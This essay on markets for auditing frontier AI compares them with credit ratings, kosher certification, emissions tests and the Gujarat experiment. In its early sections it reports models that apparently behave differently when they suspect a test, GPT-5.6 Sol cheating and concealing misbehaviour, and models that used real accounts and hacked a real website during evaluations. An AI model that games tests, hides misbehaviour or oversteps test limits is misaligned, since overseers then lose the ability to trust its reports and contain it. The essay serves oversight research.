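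Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a situation where the model understood that a high score might block its deployment or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo read its reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison samples, according to OpenAI's playbook. The reassuring result may therefore show how GPT-5.5 behaves when it suspects a sandbagging test.

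Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Heron would help a criminal in 2% of real conversations but always refuses when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, the tester will see a failure rate of about 1%. If it recognizes all of them, the tester could run a thousand trials without a failure and wrongly conclude that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A million trials would lower that estimate even further, while the true rate stayed at 2%.

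An auditor with more access can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. The reasoning helps only if it reliably indicates what the model will do. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models on the content of their reasoning, since this could teach them to hide their intentions.

METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and so would probably have caught something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A pre-release test alone can't show whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better. An auditor would also need to know how the developer trained the model and how well the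 developer's internal monitoring works.

### Too few auditors

When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to be as harmful as possible to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment because, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organizations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure or expertise. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the experiment. This is an efficient use of scarce experts, but they could only assess an experiment that OpenAI had designed and run.

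Giving auditors more records helps only if they have time to read them, and even METR's team at Anthropic is small for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. Krell has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point.

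### What auditors may publish

An auditor may also learn something important and be unable to tell the public. Contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

METR worked under similar conditions when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

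After the July and August pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report on the flaws in its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Customers who read the summary must therefore rely on OpenAI's own claim that it fixed those flaws.

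The terms at Anthropic are better for the public. Infobae describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has employee-like access. Anthropic can make METR redact information in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

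Formal rights don't remove all the pressure on auditors. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. An auditor that needs a company's permission to return will always have some reason to be tactful, even if, like METR, it takes no payment for such work.

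### Accidents during testing

Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in August in which its models exceeded the intended limits of tests run by outside partners.

One partner, AISI, asked AI agents in late July to break into simulated networks, with the models' hacking filters switched off to measure their underlying ability. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real accounts and services outside the simulation, and the rest involved another company's models. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within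 about an hour.

The other partner was Irregular, a private security-testing company. It had meant to keep its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. A model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. Irregular paused the evaluations and began to fix the environment.

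One tester was public and the other private, so the accidents aren't a reason to prefer either kind. They show that an auditor of dangerous abilities needs to be good at containment as well as testing. More auditors would mean more places where models run with their safeguards off, and a new firm with little experience could fail to contain one. A licensing body could reasonably inspect an auditor's test environment before letting the firm handle such a model.

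OpenAI planned to review how it and its partners decide on internet access, lowered safeguards, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Stricter isolation would have prevented Irregular's accident and would have taken little away from the test, which was supposed to be offline anyway. The choice is harder for AISI, because cutting off the internet stops its agents from reaching outside systems but also limits what it can learn about what they could do for a criminal who has a connection.

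## How evaluation differs from an ordinary good

The case for competing auditors assumes that buyers will reward better work. Bread buyers do this almost automatically. A customer eats the loaf the same day, can tell if it is stale, soon needs another, and suffers for a bad choice herself. A baker who sells stale bread loses business within weeks, even if his customers know nothing about baking. An AI audit has almost none of these features.

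### Who pays, who reads and who gets hurt

Northway pays for the audit of Heron, while its customers, regulators and the public rely on the report. If a criminal uses Heron to shut down a hospital's network, the attack harms patients who may never have heard of Northway or its auditor.

Unlike a person who buys bread for herself, Northway gets only part of the benefit of a better audit, and it will pay only up to what that part is worth. Suppose a more thorough audit would cost an extra $1 million, including the cost of delay, and would reduce the expected harm from Heron by $5 million. If Northway would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost sales, the better audit would save it only $500,000. It would therefore choose the cheaper audit, even though the better one would leave society $4 million better off.

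An auditor also depends more on each client than a bakery does. A bakery with a thousand regular customers loses little if one of them leaves. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor might have five clients, and losing Northway could cost it a fifth of its income. Unlike a bakery, the auditor might also lose a client because its work is good.

### Quality that stays hidden

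Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose qualities everyone knows. Clothes are a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine is an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards.

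Car repair is a typical credence good. A driver whose car runs well with a new gearbox still doesn't know whether the old one needed replacing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after paying, because the expert may have charged for work he didn't do or done work they didn't need.

An audit has the same problem. If Heron causes no serious harm for a year, the auditor may have been thorough, or Heron may have been harmless all along. If Heron does cause harm, the auditor may have been careless or may have missed something nobody could have found. An audit also has a problem that car repair doesn't, because the driver wants the truth about her gearbox, while Northway may be happy with a shallow report that makes Heron look safe. The readers of such a report lose out, but they didn't hire the auditor and can't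 dismiss it.

Others can check some parts of an audit. A second tester can repeat the test on the forty networks, and anyone with the logs can see whether Northway's monitor was running. The confidentiality terms that developers impose make an audit harder to judge because they limit what the auditor can publish about its methods and evidence.

### Findings that anyone can copy

An auditor who finds a way past Heron's filters can tell a hundred people for almost nothing, whereas a baker must bake another loaf for each customer. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that information is hard to sell because any buyer can reproduce it cheaply and pass it on. Buyers also can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. The seller can keep it secret or get legal protection for it, but then people who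 could have used it at no extra cost go without. Arrow concluded that a free market probably puts too little money into producing knowledge.

Suppose a new method of detecting sandbagging costs $2 million to develop and is worth $500,000 to each of ten developers, or $5 million in total. If an auditor sells it to one client and the other nine developers copy it from the published report, the auditor takes in $500,000 and has a net loss of $1.5 million. If the auditor keeps the method secret and sells it to five clients, it takes in $2.5 million and makes a profit of $500,000. But the other five developers go without the method, and outside experts can't check whether it works.

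Even when a secret is well protected, others can get some of its value for free. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists heat, which prompts another inventor to examine related metals. Likewise, other auditors who hear that an attack worked on Heron learn where to look in rival models, and Northway's auditor can't charge them for the hint.

Arrow saw "a strong case for centralized decision making" where information is hard to pass on and buyers can't judge its value in advance. For AI audits, this seems to support funding new tests centrally more than having one body run them all. A government or charity could fund a method and publish it, and auditors could then compete to apply it well.

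### The missing price

In Hayek's example, a rise in the price of tin leads manufacturers to use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. An auditor's fee can't show how dangerous a model is in the same way, because it depends mainly on the hours worked. If Heron's audit takes 1,500 hours at $300 an hour, Northway pays $450,000 whether Heron turns out to be harmless or able to black out a city. A dangerous model may take longer to examine, but so may a harmless one whose developer keeps untidy records. Someone who knew every audit fee in the industry still couldn't rank the models by risk, and a customer who saw the fees would have no reason to use any particular model less.

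Changing the form of the contract doesn't solve this. Billing by the hour resembles the cost-plus contracts that Arrow describes in military purchasing, where the government pays a supplier's costs plus a fee because nobody can predict them, and it similarly weakens the incentive to be efficient. Under a fixed fee, each extra hour of investigation reduces the auditor's profit. A bonus for each serious flaw would reward discovery, but also exaggeration. An insurance premium comes closer to a price for danger, since an insurer that underestimates the danger loses money.

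### Strict and lax auditors in one market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can collapse when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Its main example was the used-car market, where bad cars are called "lemons".

In his model, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars that are worth 1 or less to them, so the average quality on sale is 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75 on average and won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75*p* to buyers, so nobody buys.

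Suppose a strict audit costs $1.2 million and a lax one $400,000. Customers trust a product more if they know its audit was strict, so a report known to be strict is worth $1.5 million to the developer, while one known to be lax is worth $500,000. As long as customers can tell the difference, developers have good reason to buy strict audits, which gain them $300,000 rather than $100,000.

Now suppose that half the auditors are strict, but customers can't tell strict audits from lax ones. Customers will then value every report at the average, $1 million. That is less than a strict audit costs, so strict auditors must either close or relax their standards. Once they do, customers expect every audit to be lax and value each report at only $500,000. Strict auditors could cover their costs only if they made up at least 70% of the market. At exactly 70%, they would break even, while a lax auditor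 would make a profit of $800,000 on each report.

Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as what cheated buyers lose. In AI, careful developers would be among those who lose. If Northway had made Heron unusually safe, it could no longer prove this with a strict audit, and would have less reason to make its next model as safe.

The audit example assumes that customers learn nothing about individual auditors. Akerlof described several institutions that reduce this kind of uncertainty, including guarantees, licences and brand names. An auditor could guarantee its work, but a firm worth a few million dollars couldn't cover the losses from a billion-dollar cyberattack. A licence helps if the licensing body can tell strict auditors from lax ones. A brand name lets dissatisfied customers switch to another auditor, but they first have to find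 out that the audit was poor.

### How slowly a reputation forms

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without help from the courts. They found that even if every customer would hear about cheating, the seller must expect to earn more from staying honest than from cheating once and losing its customers. This generally requires a price above the usual competitive level, because a seller that only just covers its costs has little to lose when customers leave. Fierce price competition among auditors could therefore make them less reliable.

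Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers know about a seller's cheating by the time they next buy, which is far from true when disasters are rare. If a strict auditor has five clients whose systems each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, the first failure takes about 20 years on average. For a lax auditor with five clients whose systems each have a 2% chance, it takes about 10 years.

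After ten years, the strict auditor has a 61% chance of a clean record and the lax one 36%. If we started out thinking an auditor was equally likely to be strict or lax, ten clean years should raise our confidence that it is strict to only 62%. To reach 95% we would need 58 clean years, which even a strict auditor would achieve only about 5% of the time. By then the auditor's staff and methods, and the kind of AI it examines, would have changed completely.

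This delay greatly increases the premium that an auditor needs to stay honest. Let *m* be the yearly premium it earns above its costs and *g* the yearly saving from cutting corners. Let *i* be the interest rate. Suppose that clients leave for good after the first failure, which has a yearly chance of *a* for a strict auditor and *b* for a lax one. The strict auditor's future profits are worth *m*/(*i* + *a*) today, and the lax auditor's are worth (*m* + *g*)/(*i* + *b*). Strictness pays if

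*m* ≥ *g*(*i* + *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

With a saving of $200,000 and an interest rate of 5%, a premium of $10,000 a year is enough if clients always catch a lax auditor within a year and never wrongly blame a strict one. With the rare disasters above, *a* is about 5% and *b* about 10%, so the premium must be $400,000 a year, or $80,000 for each client. The strict auditor needs such a large premium partly because it will probably lose its business eventually through bad luck.

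Reputation works much better for frequent, visible faults. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds in 1% of conversations under a strict auditor and 2% under a lax one. In 2,000 conversations, we would expect 20 wrong answers under the strict auditor and 40 under the lax one, with typical variation of 4 to 6, so the shop could learn more about its auditor in a month than a frontier developer's customers would in decades.

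The record of other certifiers also gives reason for doubt. According to *Intermediaries revisited*, critics have accused even the best-established certifiers of laxity and collusion, although scholars of law and economics usually claim that reputation keeps certifiers almost infallible. The Cato Institute describes a case in which a private food-safety auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof at its plants.

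### Why kosher certification works

Private certification sometimes succeeds even for credence goods, such as kosher food. Shoppers can't taste whether food complies with Jewish dietary law, and in America they used to have good reason to be suspicious. In 1925, New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. By the late 1930s, the city and state had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

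*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes how private agencies succeeded where those inspectors had failed. The largest, the Orthodox Union, certifies about half a million products a year. Its lawyers investigate around 500 questionable uses of its symbol and take action in about 50. These are the agency's own figures and leave out unnoticed mistakes, but government data also look good. Between 2005 and 2010, New York State inspected industrial kosher plants over 3,700 times and found four violations of its kosher fraud law.

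Lytton attributes this to five features of the market and two of the community around it. The table compares them with conditions in frontier AI (the most advanced models) and in everyday AI products such as shop chatbots. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

| Condition | Kosher food | Frontier AI | Everyday AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want certification enough for companies to pay for it | Yes; it accounts for perhaps 2–20% of a typical product's sales | Weak; some developers invite auditors in, but can limit what they see | Plausible where business customers insist on it |
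| Certifiers compete on reliability | Yes | Weak; few auditors, and their mistakes may not show for years | Plausible, because many mistakes show up in use |
| Certifiers rely on each other's work | Yes; a biscuit is kosher only if its vanilla extract is | Partly; a scandal at one auditor could discredit others | Yes, when a product runs on another company's model |
| A few large certifiers coordinate standards | Yes; five agencies have over 80% of the market | Few capable auditors, but no settled methods | Uncertain |
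| Some customers watch closely | Yes; the 8% who are religious Jews | Outsiders can find jailbreaks, but not most rare dangers | Yes for obvious errors, less so for hidden bias |
| Certifiers share a sense of mission | Yes, a religious one | Yes, at non-profits such as METR | Probably weaker |
| People in the field know each other | Yes | Yes, including developers' own staff | Probably less |

Everyday AI products meet more of the conditions. Suppose a software company builds a booking assistant for clinics on top of Heron. The assistant's auditor has to rely on the audit of Heron, just as a biscuit's certifier relies on the vanilla extract's certifier. The auditor therefore has a commercial reason to check that audit, and more skill to do so than the clinics. But some faults stay hidden even in ordinary products. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether hiring software treats people like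 her unfairly, because the pattern shows only across many applicants.

Compared with kosher certification, frontier AI mainly lacks customers who pay close attention. Observant Jews are vigilant because they bear the harm themselves, as many believe that eating non-kosher food damages the soul even if they do it by mistake. They read labels, notice when a "dairy-free" product lists milk, and phone the agency. They also get regular practice. An industry expert told Lytton that a major agency issues an alert about a mistake every day, and that this honesty makes customers trust the agencies more. AI auditors could not build trust by reporting a catastrophe every day, but they could do something similar by publishing the smaller faults they had missed.

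Close social ties could help or hurt. Lytton thinks they help, because certifiers who know each other pass on news about who is cutting corners. But an auditor who is friends with Northway's engineers may find it harder to embarrass them.

An AI developer can also gain more from cheating than a maker of packaged food. Kosher fraud was common in fresh meat, which needed a specially trained slaughterer and constant supervision, so a butcher who faked it saved a lot on each cut. Packaged food changed this because a factory could spread the cost of a few inspections over hundreds of thousands of packets. An AI developer can likewise spread an audit fee over millions of users, at perhaps ten cents each, but the fee is only a small part of what an honest audit might cost it. If a bad result delayed Heron by a month and each month of sales was worth $50 million, Northway would have far more to gain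 from a lenient auditor than a biscuit factory would.

Lytton says that two successful examples, kosher food and fire safety, don't justify a general preference for private certification, which may do worse where these conditions are missing. In Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013), he contrasts kosher agencies with private food-safety auditors, some of whom lowered their standards to compete for clients. The state could also still prosecute the worst frauds in kosher food.

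### Rare fires and watchful insurers

Fire safety may be a better precedent for frontier AI than kosher food, because a serious fire is rare in any one building and can spread to the neighbours. In Lytton's account, the certifier is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began testing building materials and electrical appliances in the 1890s with money from insurers. The insurers served as the vigilant customers. They required UL-approved materials in the buildings they covered, investigated fires for signs that UL had been too lenient, and told UL and each other what they found.

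An insurer with 100,000 buildings saw many fires every year, so it could learn faster than a home owner, who might never see one. There are far fewer frontier AI systems to learn from, and the worst kinds of disaster may have no precedent. Insurers, or anyone else who took on their role, would have to learn largely from near misses and smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, which developers would have to report.

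UL stopped depending on insurers for money in 1916 and relied on manufacturers' fees instead, much as an auditor would rely on Northway's. To protect its judgement, it charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed. An AI auditor could easily copy this rule. It would remove one reason for leniency, but a client unhappy with a failure could still take its next product to another auditor.

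## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even if Northway pays a flat fee for every audit, pass or fail, it can still choose the auditor and, often, which results the public sees. This allows auditor shopping, in which a developer chooses the auditor, or the audit result, most favourable to it. Auditor shopping can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Under the leading proposals for licensed private auditors, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

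### The arithmetic of shopping

Suppose an audit scores Heron's safeguards from 0 to 100, and 75 is a pass. Heron's true score is 70, so it should fail. But auditors' scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 5, so a single honest auditor will pass Heron about 16% of the time.

Suppose Northway hires three auditors, who work separately, and publishes only the best result. Heron fails only if all three fail it, which happens about 60% of the time (0.84<sup>3</sup>), so it passes about 40% of the time. If Northway had to publish all three scores and the average counted, the auditors' errors would partly cancel. The average would have a standard deviation of 5/√3, or about 2.9, so Heron would pass only about 4% of the time.

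| Auditors hired | Heron passes if only the best score counts | Heron passes if the average counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.1% |

The same auditors can give the public better or worse information, depending on what developers have to disclose. Suppose half of all systems have a true score of 70 and half have 80, and only those at 80 should pass. If each developer hires one auditor, 84% of the systems that pass have a true score of 80. If each hires three and publishes only the best score, that share falls to 71%. If the average of the three scores counts instead, it rises to 96%.

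The best of three scores is about 4 points too high on average. Readers could correct for this if they knew Northway had picked the best score, but Northway has no reason to tell them. It could also keep hiring auditors until one passed Heron, which would take about six attempts on average. At $450,000 each, the middle of the estimated range for a level 1 audit, this would cost about $2.8 million, which is far less than a month's delay would cost if it meant losing $50 million in sales.

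Some auditors are also more lenient than others. An auditor who adds 4 points to please clients would pass Heron 42% of the time, so hiring this one auditor would help Northway slightly more than picking the best of three honest results. Averaging the results of three such auditors helps little, because Heron would still pass 36% of the time. Publishing every result prevents a developer from exploiting lucky errors but doesn't correct a bias the auditors share.

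A developer can shop for a lenient auditor before there are any results to publish. Northway might describe Heron to several auditors, ask how each would approach the work, and hire the one whose approach sounds least strict. The others never produce a report, so requiring Northway to publish every report wouldn't reveal this.

### Why competition might reveal more

Some economic theory suggests that competition between certifiers helps the public. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn what sellers know and choose how much of it to tell buyers. In a certain class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn.

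For example, suppose the values buyers place on the products in a market are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and only the sellers know each product's value. A certifier that reveals each product's exact value can charge a seller no more than the product is worth. Its most profitable flat fee is $50, which half of the sellers will pay, so it earns an average of $25 per seller in the market.

The certifier can earn more by revealing less. Suppose it sets a standard so low that practically every product passes, so buyers learn almost nothing from a certificate. They will pay $50, the average value, for a certified product and assume that an uncertified one is worthless. Every seller will then pay almost $50 for a certificate, and the certifier will earn twice as much as before.

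A rival can undermine this arrangement by offering to reveal exact values for $10. Even if the first certifier cuts its own fee to $10, a seller with a $90 product keeps $80 with the rival and only $40 with the first certifier. Sellers with products worth more than $50 therefore leave. The average value of the remaining products falls to $25, so the better sellers in that group leave too, and this continues until hardly anyone but the sellers of the worst products wants the uninformative certificate. Unlike in a market for lemons, the good products don't leave the market, because the rival's certificate distinguishes them from the rest.

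Later work also found that a certifier's profit and the public's interest can diverge. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* lets producers choose the quality of their products and finds that a monopoly certifier provides noisy signals of that quality. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) found that the best design for the certifier leaves only some sellers informed about their own product. A seller who learns something bad can then stay silent and look like one who learned nothing. Similarly, customers who see no audit of Heron can't tell whether Northway never had one or decided not to publish it.

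A single private AI auditor funded by fees might certify that every model meets a low standard and charge a high price for the certification. This concern doesn't apply directly to a state evaluator, which has no profit to maximize, though it may have other reasons to withhold information.

### Why competition might feed shopping

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, reached the opposite conclusion about the agencies that rate bonds and other investments. In their model, a company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad:

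1. The company asks a rating agency for an assessment. The agency gets a signal about the investment's quality, which is right more often than not.
2. The agency shows the company the rating it proposes to give.
3. The company pays only if it wants the rating published. Otherwise it can try another agency.
4. Some investors understand these incentives and adjust for them. Others take a published rating at face value.

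Suppose each agency's signal is right 80% of the time and the agencies report honestly. With one agency, a bad investment gets a good rating 20% of the time. With two, at least one rates it good 36% of the time, and the company publishes that rating. A second rating could give investors more information, but the company decides whether to publish it.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found that two credit rating agencies serve the market worse than one under a broad range of conditions. When they extended their model so that the agencies' reputations develop over two periods, one agency was always better. They quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, who acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

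Companies gain most from shopping for an auditor when assessments are unreliable. Bolton and colleagues describe a model from Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) in which rating agencies report honestly, but noisier information gives companies more opportunity to shop. In the audit example, if auditors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, Northway's chance of getting a pass from at least one of three auditors rises from 40% to 67%. AI evaluations can be very noisy, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

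The agencies in the model can also inflate their ratings, and they weigh the extra business against the damage to their reputation if the investment fails. They are more tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when failures are rarer and more investors are trusting, and when the client is important to them. In one sample of securities built from risky mortgages, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals. The most advanced AI models come from an even smaller group of companies.

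The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about certifiers and readers. In Lizzeri's theory, certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule, and buyers correctly infer what it means when a seller has no certificate. In the other theory, rating agencies make no such commitment, and some readers take their ratings at face value. Competition between AI auditors should therefore work better where customers are sceptical and know how many auditors a developer approached.

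A law that requires audits could make readers less sceptical of them. Bolton and colleagues suggest that rules restricting fund managers to highly rated investments encourage them to take ratings at face value. If the law accepted a certificate from any licensed auditor, a clinic that wanted to use Heron would have little reason to ask how Northway had chosen its auditor.

### Emissions tests and credit ratings

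In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions and drivers choose the garage, which makes this market useful for studying the effects of competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 facilities and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

The pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher with one more rival nearby. Only 7% of cars fail, so about one in every 100 cars that should fail passes because of the extra rival. The effect was slightly larger when the researchers accounted for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

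The study is observational, and garages in crowded areas could differ in other ways. They might learn tricks from each other, for example. So Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. These facilities didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. It had more effect on tests that were easier to manipulate.

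Garages have a clear motive to be lenient. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. The state inspected the garages, and in 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but the leniency persisted.

New facilities were the most lenient, probably because they had few customers and needed more. That is a bad sign for AI auditing, where nearly all auditors are new. Non-profits that take no payment from developers have less to gain from leniency, but if the market expanded rapidly, many firms would enter it needing their first clients.

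New York also fixed the price of a test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't attract drivers with a lower price, so they had more reason to compete on leniency. A government that fixed the fee for AI audits but let developers choose the auditor could cause the same problem.

Credit rating is closer to AI auditing in one respect, because a few large firms do most of the work. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied corporate bond ratings as Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They compared industries and years in which Fitch had a larger share of the ratings with those in which it had a smaller one. Bennett and colleagues report the main finding, that the arrival of a third agency raised ratings. Bolton and colleagues note that the quality of the ratings deteriorated as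 Fitch became a greater threat, which suggests that the higher ratings didn't simply reflect better bonds.

Both markets fit the theory of shopping better than Lizzeri's theory. This makes sense for car tests, because the driver only wants to pass, and no buyer reads the certificate or rewards a strict garage.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

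Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these strict rules, plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment in two regions. The sample was all 473 plants there that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

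1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The visits were unannounced, but everyone knew the odds.
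4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors' readings for airborne particles were especially inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the repeated readings put 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

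The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. It did impose those penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. More honest audits might have had little effect on pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

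Some false reporting continued under the new rules. 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. However, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Auditors under the old rules also reported more accurately if a college had recently repeated one of their readings, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

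Higher pay for auditors, checks on their work, and assigning them to plants may each depend on the others to be effective. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, a plant can still pay them on the side for a good report. If somebody checks their work but plants choose the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. An assigned auditor may skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

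The effect may not be the same size in AI auditing, where repeating an audit is harder. A second team can measure a chimney's smoke ten days later with the same equipment. To repeat part of Heron's audit, a second team would need the same version of Heron, the same harness and the same access to Northway's logs. It couldn't repeat an interview with an engineer who now knows what the auditors are looking for. Repeated tests would therefore work best for the parts of an audit that produce a number.

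### Inspecting the auditors

Accounting provides some evidence on a less drastic remedy, which is to let companies choose their auditor but have an inspector oversee the auditors. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron.

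*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studies foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect these companies' auditors, while others, including China at the time, did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

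This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because countries were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those that refuse inspections may differ in other ways that affect audits. It still suggests that auditors do better work when an inspector might look at it, even if the client hires and pays them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that screen or score job applicants. Employers that use such a tool must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.8 for women. The law sets no pass mark, and employers or the companies that sell the tools hire the auditors.

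For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, or about 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The law, New York City's Local Law 144, covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool does. So an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is breaking it.

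An employer could use this freedom to publish only favorable audits. It could have a tool audited, see a poor ratio, conclude that a human recruiter really makes the decisions, and publish nothing. The study doesn't show how often this happens, but the published ratios may well be better than those of the tools in use overall.

The city also did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them.

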